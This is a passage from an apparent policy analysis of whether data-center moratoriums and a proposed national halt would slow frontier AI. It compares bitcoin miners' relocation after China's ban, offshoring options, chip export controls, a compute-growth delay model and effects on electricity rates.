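| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The total computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide, which anyone can estimate from the currency's public ledger, fell by about half between mid-May and early July. It returned to its old peak by December, about seven months after the crackdown began. New machines sped up the recovery, as miners were buying them eagerly because the price of bitcoin reached a record in November.

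The American share doubled by August mostly because closures in China shrank the world total, not because Chinese machines moved to the United States. If every Chinese mine had closed and nobody else had added a machine, the American share would still have risen from 17 to 31 percent. Most of the growth in American mining came later. By January the American share was a little higher and the world total had recovered, so mining in the United States had more than doubled.

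The zero for China in August is also misleading. Cambridge gets its figures from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the coins. The pools can see where their members connect from, but Chinese miners could hide by connecting through servers abroad. In September, China's share jumped back to 22 percent, too fast for anyone to have rebuilt an industry. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had kept working in secret, using small scattered sites and off-grid power, and had become less careful about hiding over time. Four years after the ban, Reuters reported an industry estimate that China still had about 14 percent of the world's mining.

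Based on Cambridge's estimates of bitcoin's total electricity use, the covert mines of early 2022 probably drew 2 or 3 GW, which is a lot to hide from a government with so much control over its power companies. An AI company couldn't hide a frontier campus this way, because the chips need to be together, and a site that draws a gigawatt is visible from space. It could more easily hide a few thousand chips used to run a finished model.

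### Why miners could move so fast

China's miners drew roughly 5 to 7 GW before the ban, about as much as the Nexus Hubbard campus alone is meant to use. They replaced that power in months because they could take it wherever they found it, a few megawatts at a time. A miner could ship machines to a site beside an underused power plant and switch them on once the site had a transformer and an internet connection. An AI developer that loses a 1 GW site has to find most of that gigawatt in one place and then build for a year or two.

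Bitcoin's rules also reward miners for replacing lost capacity. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins each day however many machines are running, so when the Chinese mines shut down, every miner elsewhere earned more. Bitcoin also kept processing transactions almost normally with half its machines switched off. A shortage of AI computing would raise prices too, but less computing would be available until somebody built more. For AI-risk advocates, this is the most encouraging difference, since a temporary loss of capacity would at least slow some of the work they worry about.

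Some governments that took in the miners soon regretted it. Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power, ran short of electricity in autumn 2021, and its grid operator cut miners off in January 2022. Many of them had to move for the second time in a year. AI developers who leave one state for another face a similar risk, as the Texas pause showed, and they could lose much more if the new state reversed its policy after they had started building.

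## Whether a national ban would move frontier AI abroad

If Congress halted data center construction across the United States, developers couldn't move blocked projects to another state, but they could move them abroad. When Sanders introduced his bill, the newsletter Understanding AI raised this possibility, citing the gigawatt data center that OpenAI is building in the United Arab Emirates.

People who warn that a ban would send AI abroad may mean that American companies would build their next data centers overseas and train much the same models there, or that those companies would stall while Chinese rivals kept adding chips and caught up. In either case, the world could still have less AI computing than it would without the ban, which is what AI-risk advocates want.

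A national ban could move some AI development abroad and help China while still reducing the total capacity built worldwide. Suppose American companies plan to add 10 GW of data-center capacity at home next year and a ban stops all of it. If they build 3 GW overseas instead, and Chinese companies buy enough of the unused chips to fill another 1 GW, the world has 6 GW less than planned. The actual proportions depend mainly on how fast companies can build elsewhere and whether they can get chips there.

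### What decides where a data center goes

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate what the same 100 MW AI data center would be worth in ten countries over a twelve-year life. The researchers, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, want democracies to build more of the world's AI infrastructure, and they oppose Sanders's bill.

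One study found that speed matters most. It valued a typical American data-center site at roughly $10 billion and found that opening it a year late would cost more than a doubling of its electricity price.

| Change to a 100 MW American data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks disappear | $338 million |
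| Opening three months late | about $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million |

Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model. Computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labor does little to attract builders.

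The researchers estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to its first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The UAE therefore ranks first, and a site there is worth about 3.5 percent more than one in the second-ranked United States. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

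These figures rest on some debatable assumptions. In the model, chips rent for $10 an hour at first and run 70 percent of the time, owners replace them every four years, and a site earns the same revenue in every country. A new 100 MW data center therefore takes in nearly $200 million a month, about twice the rate Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius in New Jersey, although the model's price falls as newer chips come out. If actual rents are lower, delay costs less. The researchers also have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and they leave out early land permitting, where American opponents have the most power.

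The model is more useful for predicting where a company would go than whether it would leave. A company that expected a one-year halt might wait, since waiting would cost about 5.5 percent of the site's value and building in a slower country could easily cost as much. Sanders's bill has no end date, which makes leaving more attractive.

A 100 MW site is also too small for frontier training. The researchers compared returns on a single site of that size, so their results provide little evidence about whether Finland or the UAE could power fifty of them.

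### Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity by 2020. The pause lasted until 2022, and the following year the government chose four operators to build about 80 MW between them. Capacity still grew, from about 1 GW around the end of the pause to 1.4 GW in 2024, partly because builders were finishing projects already approved.

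Growth was much faster across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which had about 10 MW in 2021. In 2024 the research firm DC Byte counted 1.6 GW there, though most of that was under construction or only planned. A data center in Johor can serve customers in Singapore almost as quickly as one in Singapore, so developers lost little by moving.

Singapore's pause on new data centers was only one cause of the growth in Johor. Demand for cloud computing rose during the pandemic and again with the AI boom, and Malaysia sped up power connections for data centers. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips at home could rent them in Johor. Singapore has so little land and power that some of this growth would probably have gone to Johor even without the pause.

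In late 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operator to consider whether a proposed data center was in an area short of power. In practice, this closed Dublin to most new data centers until about 2028. Yet data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had grid contracts kept adding servers. Some developers tried to connect to gas pipelines instead, and others built elsewhere in Europe, but it is hard to tell how many left because of the limits. In December 2025, the regulator reopened grid connections to data centers that supply their own generation.

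Sanders's bill would stop upgrades and work in progress as well as new projects, so American companies couldn't keep expanding for years as companies in Ireland did. Moving abroad would also be harder for them than it was for Singapore's developers, who were adding tens of megawatts at a time for customers in a neighboring country, where most buyers could get American chips without a license.

### Where a gigawatt could go

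Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centers will draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. A constant draw of 100 GW would use about 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the Gulf countries together generated in 2023. So no single destination could take over the American buildout, though several might take a few gigawatts each.

The UAE has the most advanced plans. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, will serve OpenAI and its partners. Its first 200 MW, which was due in 2026, is about 3 percent of the power that the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas is meant to use. Even the full Abu Dhabi campus would be half the size of the 10 GW campus that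 OpenAI agreed in August to lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

On March 7, 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). A month later, Iran released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

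*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the later phases of the project will probably be a network of sites around the country, some of them underground, with air defenses. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, says work is progressing as planned. For frontier training, a scattered network would be a poorer substitute for a Texas campus than a single large site would be.

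Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated that if the war delays construction by six months and modestly raises building and insurance costs, a site in the UAE becomes worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In their prolonged-war case, with a year's delay and higher costs, it is worth 7.8 percent less and the UAE falls to sixth place. A company that couldn't build in America might still accept those losses, provided it could find insurers and engineers willing to take the risk. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, says its plan for more than 6 GW remains on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf Data Center Projects Press Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026).

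The other leading candidates are safer but have less power ready. Finland issues permits in parallel and has spare wind power, but its transmission lines are congested. Finland generates only about 80 TWh a year, and a 5 GW campus running at full capacity would use more than half of that. Sweden, Norway and Denmark also offer cheap energy or fast permits. But in June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major known AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than one Amazon campus in Indiana.

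Canada has abundant hydroelectric power and is an obvious choice for an American company, but a developer there may have to wait for a grid connection. In 2025 Alberta, which has courted AI companies, limited new connections for large users to a total of 1,200 MW through 2028.

India generates about 1,900 TWh a year, more than twice as much as the Gulf, and is offering foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. The tax holiday could be worth over half a billion dollars to a 100 MW site, about as much as opening a year sooner. But a new power line between Indian states typically takes 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes. The American company Colt opened a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

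Malaysia already has data centers in Johor, but since November 19 exporters have needed a U.S. export license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region (Park, 2026, *U.S. Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centers*). Malaysia is also considering a law to oversee data centers and the advanced chips in them.

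Few of these controls would stop an American company from moving. The November rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the rule is mainly about Chinese customers. A data center now needs a license for chips if it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

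The UAE is even more open. Under a July rule, eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, can bring AI chips into the country without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Anthropic isn't on the list but could apply, and the government promises a decision within 30 days. G42 has the same privilege only until April 2027, unless it becomes an American company or gets a new approval.

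### The bill's export ban

Sanders's bill would reverse this policy by banning exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires from Congress.

The United States could probably enforce such a ban on most of the world's supply of AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia design nearly all the leading AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make using American technology. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production was 1 to 4 percent of American AI chip production in 2025 and expect it to be 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

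With both halves of the bill in force, AI data centers in the United States couldn't install new American chips, and almost no foreign ones could buy them. World AI capacity would grow very slowly, because China would be the only large source of new chips outside American control. The bill would therefore slow the growth of AI computing much more than any state's pause would. It would also eliminate most of Nvidia's sales, so the industry would fight it hard.

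About a quarter of the world's advanced AI computing was outside the United States in 2025, including 14 percent in China, and those chips could keep running under a national ban. American companies could partly get around the ban by renting time on the chips in friendly countries.

The word "comparable" creates another loophole, because the U.S. Senate text doesn't specify how close a foreign law must be or how anyone would judge it. A strict Commerce Secretary could reject almost every country for failing a single condition, such as the one on union jobs, while one who disliked the ban could accept weak foreign laws and reopen most of the world.

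Smuggling is a smaller problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 140,000 chips would fill a data center of roughly 200 MW, which is enough for serious AI research but far smaller than a frontier campus. Smugglers often buy from companies in third countries that imported the chips legally, and a ban on nearly all exports would cut off most of those sellers. But the chips that still reached foreign buyers would be worth much more, and American officials would have to watch many more borders.

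They would also have less help from allies. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. American partners and the industry protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sanders's ban would be much harsher, since few countries could buy any chips for large-scale AI. It would probably cover Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply the factories, chipmaking machines and memory that Nvidia depends on. Their governments could pass similar laws, as Sanders hopes, or refuse to help enforce the ban. Over several years, their companies might also learn to make AI chips without American technology.

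### What China would gain or lose

The export ban would hurt Chinese AI companies more than current policy does. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China easier by letting officials consider them case by case. The US government approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the four Chinese companies highlighted by a House committee are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms.

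The records list the sales of these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show that any arrived. If all the chips did arrive, they would need about 1.2 GW at 1.4 kilowatts each. China could easily supply that, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Its companies are short of chips, so an export ban would slow them in a way that a halt on American data-center construction would not.

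If American AI computing capacity stood still, the time China needed to catch up would depend on how fast its chip production grew. Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 14 percent, as in 2025, and that a year's American chip production equals all the capacity installed worldwide so far. China would need about 30 years to close the gap if it added 2 percent of that amount every year, but only five if it started at 2 percent and doubled its production each year.

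That is only a rough guide, and it compares chips, not models. Chinese models are only some months behind American ones, so a Chinese company might match them long before China had as many chips. American companies would keep improving their models with the chips they had, but Chinese companies would be improving theirs and adding chips. So an export ban would keep a determined China from catching up for a few years at most, unless China agreed to slow down too.

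Without the export ban, China would gain much more. With no new American data centers to supply, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for more sales to China, and its shareholders would put the same pressure on officials.

### American oversight without the export clause

A law halting construction nationally could easily pass without including export controls. Hawley and Pallone called for moratoriums because of electricity rates and pollution, and a law written for those reasons wouldn't need to cover chip exports. Under the current rules, OpenAI and seven other companies could then move chips meant for Texas to the UAE without a license.

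The U.S. government would still have power over American companies that trained their models abroad. It could require OpenAI to submit a model for testing wherever the company had trained it, and it could refuse to let more chips leave the country. But it would lose some practical control over the data centers. Under American law, inspectors can visit a campus in Texas and a court can order it to shut down. Doing either in Abu Dhabi would require the host government's cooperation.

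Host governments would also gain influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country that hosts data centers can tax them, inspect them and require their owners to work with local partners. They worry about relying too heavily on the Gulf states, which have close ties to China and an interest in using AI for surveillance. The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, but it might ask for more if American companies had nowhere else to build.

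The models would be harder to protect. A company that trains or runs a model overseas has to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, on computers there. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The Diffusion Rule had created an export control for the weights of some advanced models, but the November rule removed it.

Congress could avoid much of this without banning all exports. For example, it could require a license for any overseas AI site above 100 MW that serves an American company, and grant licenses only in countries that admit American inspectors. This would do less to slow AI than Sanders's version, but allies would find it much easier to accept.

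At the UAE's average pace, an overseas site approved on the day the halt began would run its first chips almost two years later. Until then, the world would add much less AI computing than companies had planned, even without an export ban. More overseas campuses would open as the halt continued. Without export controls, most of the benefit to AI-risk advocates would therefore come in the first two years, and most of the loss of oversight after that.

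## How long blocked power would delay frontier AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the estimate, notes that it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, so the actual delay is probably shorter. In March, a critic of Sanders's bill thought a year-long national freeze might delay progress by months. Both estimates could be right, because a single state may account for a tiny share of new computing, while the whole country accounts for most of it.

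### A simple model

Masley gives Narayanan's result without the working, but a simple growth model produces the same number. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

Call the world's stock of AI compute at the start of the year 1, and suppose it normally grows to G by the end, so that the year's additions are G − 1. A one-year block removes a net share b of those additions, counting only capacity that nobody builds elsewhere. The stock then reaches

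G′ = 1 + (G − 1)(1 − b)

instead of G. If growth afterwards returns to its usual rate, the world stays behind by the time it takes to grow from G′ to G:

delay = ln(G/G′) / ln(G) years.

Suppose compute triples every year and a ban removes a fifth of the additions. After one year, the stock is 2.6 times its starting size instead of 3 times, a delay of about 48 days. If developers rebuild four-fifths of the blocked capacity elsewhere within the year, the ban removes only 4 percent of the additions and the delay falls to nine days.

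b has to be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent to give Narayanan's 5 to 10 hours. He may have reached the figure another way, for example by starting with a larger share and assuming that only part of AI progress comes from compute.

### Putting in figures for 2026

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most useful estimates of G, the yearly growth in AI compute. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. A November entry in its *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold, which gives nearly the same delay.

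| What a one-year block stops | Net share lost (b) | Delay if G = 3 | Delay if G = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with hardly any AI construction | 0.1% | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| An average state | 1.5% | 3.3 days | 3.5 days |
| A state with a fifth of the world's additions | 20% | 48 days | 50 days |
| The same state, four-fifths rebuilt elsewhere | 4% | 9 days | 9.5 days |
| The United States, 40 percent made up abroad | 45% | 119 days | 124 days |
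| The United States, nothing made up abroad | 75% | 230 days | 236 days |
| The whole world | 100% | 1 year | 1 year |

The national rows are based on the assumption that the United States gets three-quarters of new AI compute, its share of the existing stock in 2025. An average state would get a fiftieth of that. Narayanan's estimate therefore implies a state that would get roughly a tenth of the average state's share.

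New York might be such a state. Izaguirre (2026) reported Governor Hochul's pause under a headline that included the words *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. The pause's effect depends on how much AI capacity would have opened there, and judging that requires a rough world total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 GW for computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that ratio, the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide drew 13 to 18 GW. If the total passes 100 GW by 2030, as estimated in the Carnegie study, the world will add about 17 GW a year on average.

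A tenth of a percent of the 17 GW world total is 17 MW, less than half the capacity of an average American data center. If a tenth of New York's 12 GW queue would otherwise have been built over five years, blocking it would remove 240 MW a year, or 1.4 percent of the world total. Losing one full year of those additions would delay AI by about three days.

Texas's share of the world's additions is harder to estimate. If the state built the 65 GW that officials thought likely by 2032, it would add 11 GW a year, or nearly two-thirds of the world's additions. That is hard to believe, because the whole country's share is three-quarters, and some of the Texas projects aren't for AI or will slip. If Texas's share were 20 percent, a year-long halt there would delay frontier AI by 50 days. If it were 40 percent, the delay would be about 15 weeks. The pause that Governor Abbott ordered was much shorter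 than a year.

None of these delays would appear in the year of the ban, because work already under way would continue. In *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 regardless of what voters wanted in November, and think only the buildout for 2028 and later is in doubt.

### Better algorithms

The model attributes all AI progress to compute, although researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) explain in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* why this may not be a large error.

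They use a measure called the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their theory, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. A shortage of compute therefore slows both, and after a short adjustment the growth rates are proportional:

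growth of time horizon = c × growth of research and training compute,

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Under this theory, a 50-day delay in compute is also a 50-day delay in what the models can do.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

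The theory assumes that compute, not labor, limits research, which rules out AI systems improving their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more chips. Counting human staff as a separate input makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI labor might matter more. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Those agents need chips too, but far fewer than a frontier training run.

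At the other extreme, algorithms might keep improving at the same pace no matter how little compute researchers had. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that pace at about 3.5-fold a year. In that case, a year with no new compute anywhere would delay AI by a little over five months, and every other figure in the table would shrink in the same proportion. If half of algorithmic progress depends on hardware, as one commenter guessed in the online discussion of Sanders's plan, the same halt would delay AI by eight to nine months.

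Lasting restrictions would cause longer delays. Losing 20 percent of additions every year for five years would put the world about eight months behind. Whitfill and colleagues found that lasting slowdowns delay the most advanced abilities the most. They used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows around 2028 for reasons unrelated to moratoriums. Under that forecast, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. AI-risk advocates who want a long delay should therefore care more about the growth rate over many years than about any single year's ban.

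### Who goes short

The table covers all the world's compute, but most of that isn't used for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of it at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

In a shortage, the richest developers can outbid the others. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave it a large site that was already running, without the need for county approval. Epoch thinks such deals contributed to a rise of about 30 percent in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026. A ban that removed 5 percent of the world's new compute might raise the two leaders'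 costs without delaying them.

Frontier developers can't keep outbidding other users for compute forever. In an illustration by Epoch, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so they hold about 80 percent of it within five years. By then there would be few other users left to outbid, and a shortage of new data centers would constrain frontier developers directly.

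A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a company uses 2 GW for research and training and 3 GW for customers, and plans to grow both 2.6-fold in a year, for a total of 13 GW. If opponents block some of its sites and it reaches only 10 GW, it can still give research and training the planned 5.2 GW and leave 4.8 GW for customers instead of 7.8. The next model arrives on time, and customers get 38 percent less computing than planned.

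That choice gives up customer payments that would help to buy the next chips. But demand is already so far ahead of supply that the company could raise its prices. In the spring, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that couldn't buy enough compute to meet demand even with record spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. More recent figures suggest that serving customers has become much more efficient, with the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year on 2.6 times the compute.

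Protecting training by cutting off customers makes the delay to frontier AI shorter than the model suggests, perhaps much shorter if little power is blocked. It can do little against a national halt that lasts for years, because a company has a limited number of customers to cut off.

### A refusal at one of the largest campuses

Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and that a restriction on one of them would matter more than restrictions on most other campuses. A campus with just 2 percent of the world's new compute might be the only place where a particular company could do its next big training run.

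According to Epoch AI, the record for the most computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company that lost its next record-size campus and needed a year to replace it could fall well behind, but the model would estimate the resulting delay at less than five days.

Blocking one company's campus would delay that company more than it would delay the frontier. Colossus 1, Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and Meta's Prometheus have each held the record for size in little more than two years, so a rival would probably match the blocked campus within months. The blocked company could also rent capacity, as Anthropic did, or split its training between sites. A single refusal would be most useful to AI-risk advocates if one developer were far ahead and had no other way to get the computing power.

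### Upgrades and stored chips

Most moratoriums don't cover existing data centers, so owners can still replace old chips with better ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electric power at a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing power. The gap implies that each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing every year. If the whole world stopped adding power for a year but kept upgrading chips at that rate, the delay would be a little under eight months instead of twelve. The delay would probably be longer than that, since many of today's chips are too new to be worth replacing. Sanders's bill would forbid upgrades, but none of the state pauses would.

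If factories keep making chips while nobody can install them, companies could stockpile them and install them all when the ban ends. The delay would then mostly disappear, and AI might improve very suddenly. Some people who worry about AI risk think such a jump would be worse than steady growth, because researchers would have less time to notice problems as the models improved.

Some chips are always idle because it normally takes one or two quarters for a chip to go from sale to use. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, of which Epoch AI thinks 4 to 8 million weren't running yet. That backlog is the normal result of the delay. People have feared a much bigger backlog before. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a warning that chip sales were outrunning the data centers needed to house them, but the world's AI compute tripled the following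 year.

The size of the jump would depend on what the ban forbids. If it stops only grid connections, a developer can finish the building and have the chips ready when the power comes on. If it stops construction, as Sanders's bill would, the developer can't start building until the ban ends, and an American project takes about two years from approval to its first running chips. The stored chips would then go into service gradually as buildings opened.

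Storing chips is also expensive. Epoch says AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a company that stored $10 billion of them for a year could expect them to lose more than $2 billion in value. Companies would probably store chips through a short pause with a known end. During a long pause, they would order fewer chips, or install them abroad if the law allowed it. Fewer orders would discourage chipmakers from building factories, so some of the delay would outlast the ban.

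David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the group Evitable, believes that people can stop AI but need to target the chips (*The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026). Limits on making or selling chips would leave no chips to store, but a county commission could not impose them.

### Signs of delay so far

Local opposition has had no clear effect on the growth of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, but that slowdown came long before most of the moratoriums. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

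Opposition grew over the same period, with 173 new moratoriums in June 2026 compared with eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). According to Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). But most chips that went into service this year went into buildings that officials had approved earlier, so it is too soon to see the effect of the 2026 restrictions in the totals.

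Epoch also tracks individual sites through satellite images and permits. In September it covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By mid-November it covered 96, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The map adds only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects from its own list. Comparing these counts understates the opposition, because satellite images don't show projects that developers abandoned before clearing the land.

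The largest estimate of blocked capacity is 38 GW, which Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* attributes to Bernstein, an investment research firm. The world adds 17 GW a year, so 38 GW is more than two years of global additions. If all of it had been due to open in 2026, growth would have stopped, and it hasn't. Much of the 38 GW must have been planned for later years or belong to projects that developers would have dropped anyway or can still revive.

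The clearest signs that power has changed a frontier developer's plans come from two sites. OpenAI's Project Jupiter has had a long delay and switched to fuel cells, and the Texas permit pause may have delayed Anthropic's Nexus Hubbard campus by a few weeks. Both companies have other sites and kept releasing stronger models in 2026, so it's doubtful that either delay has held back a model yet.

If the buildout does slow in 2027 or 2028, opponents may not be the main reason. In *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, Korolov (2026) found that power shortages and other constraints were delaying even more projects than moratoriums were. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) attribute the coming slowdown to finances, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure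 through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Investors were already selling AI stocks in October, before the election that President Trump blamed for the November crash. Epoch concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers, but the crash makes that less certain.

Only the scarcest input limits growth at any moment. If a company can't afford to fill a campus, or can't get the chips, a county that refuses the campus does not reduce the world's compute. In that case, the model's b is much smaller than the number of blocked gigawatts suggests. It would be larger if money and chips were plentiful and suitable sites were running out.

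### What the extra time is worth

A delay of a few hours or days has no plausible effect on safety. The effect of a delay of months depends largely on how people use the time.

A delay might help even if no one makes a special effort to use it. If safety researchers keep working at their usual pace while models improve more slowly, they will have done more work by the time a dangerous model appears. But their research might slow down too. Much of it involves testing the newest models, which would arrive later, and it needs chips, which a company facing a shortage might take from safety teams before cutting back its next training run. Work that relies on older models or on theory would gain the most.

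New laws take longer than most of these delays. Sanders's bill has been in Congress for more than eight months without committee action. A year-long national halt would delay frontier AI by about that long if none of the lost buildout were made up abroad. A year-long halt in a state with a fifth of the world's additions would delay it by fifty days, which would be unlikely to change what Congress does unless a bill was already close to passing.

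There may soon be a bill to limit how fast AI systems can build their successors. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" of this kind in early December. Anthropic says it already applies a 14-day version to itself. A four-month delay could be very valuable if Congress were about to pass such a law in the spring of 2028 and the models it was meant for were due that winter, but if no law was coming, the delay would mostly postpone the danger.

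Timing is the weakest part of the case for delay. If a state refuses a permit today, most of the computing power it blocks would have come online in 2028 or later. If AI starts to automate AI research as soon as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" feared, it will run on data centers that are already operating or nearly finished, and this year's moratoriums will come too late to give anyone more time to prepare.

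## Whether climate and ratepayer objections can be met without slowing AI

If the developer of our 500 MW campus paid its full costs and ran it on clean electricity, that would meet the objections of most ratepayer groups and many climate campaigners. The developer could afford this because power costs so little compared with the computers. If the campus also opened on time, AI would advance at the same pace as before, and AI-risk advocates would have lost some of their most useful allies.

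The weak point in this argument is its assumption that new power will be ready on time. A power plant may take years to build, even if a developer quickly agrees to pay for it.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' rates. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its lines and substations and sells 10 million MWh, so it has to collect $100 per MWh. A data center then buys another 4 million MWh. If serving it adds $200 million to the utility's yearly costs, the average falls to about $86 per MWh and everyone saves. If serving it adds $600 million, the average rises to about $114, and other customers pay part of the data center's costs unless the regulator sets a separate rate for it.

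The evidence from past years is fairly reassuring for ratepayers. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, notes that some of the largest rate increases came where electricity use was falling. It says Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found similar results except in the PJM region, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rate increase after some counties got their first data center. But most of the data centers in these studies were probably much smaller than the campuses developers want to build now.

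### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM Interconnection, the region's grid operator, pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. It sets the price for this capacity by auction, and every winning plant in an area gets the same price. So when data centers push up demand, other customers pay more for existing plants.
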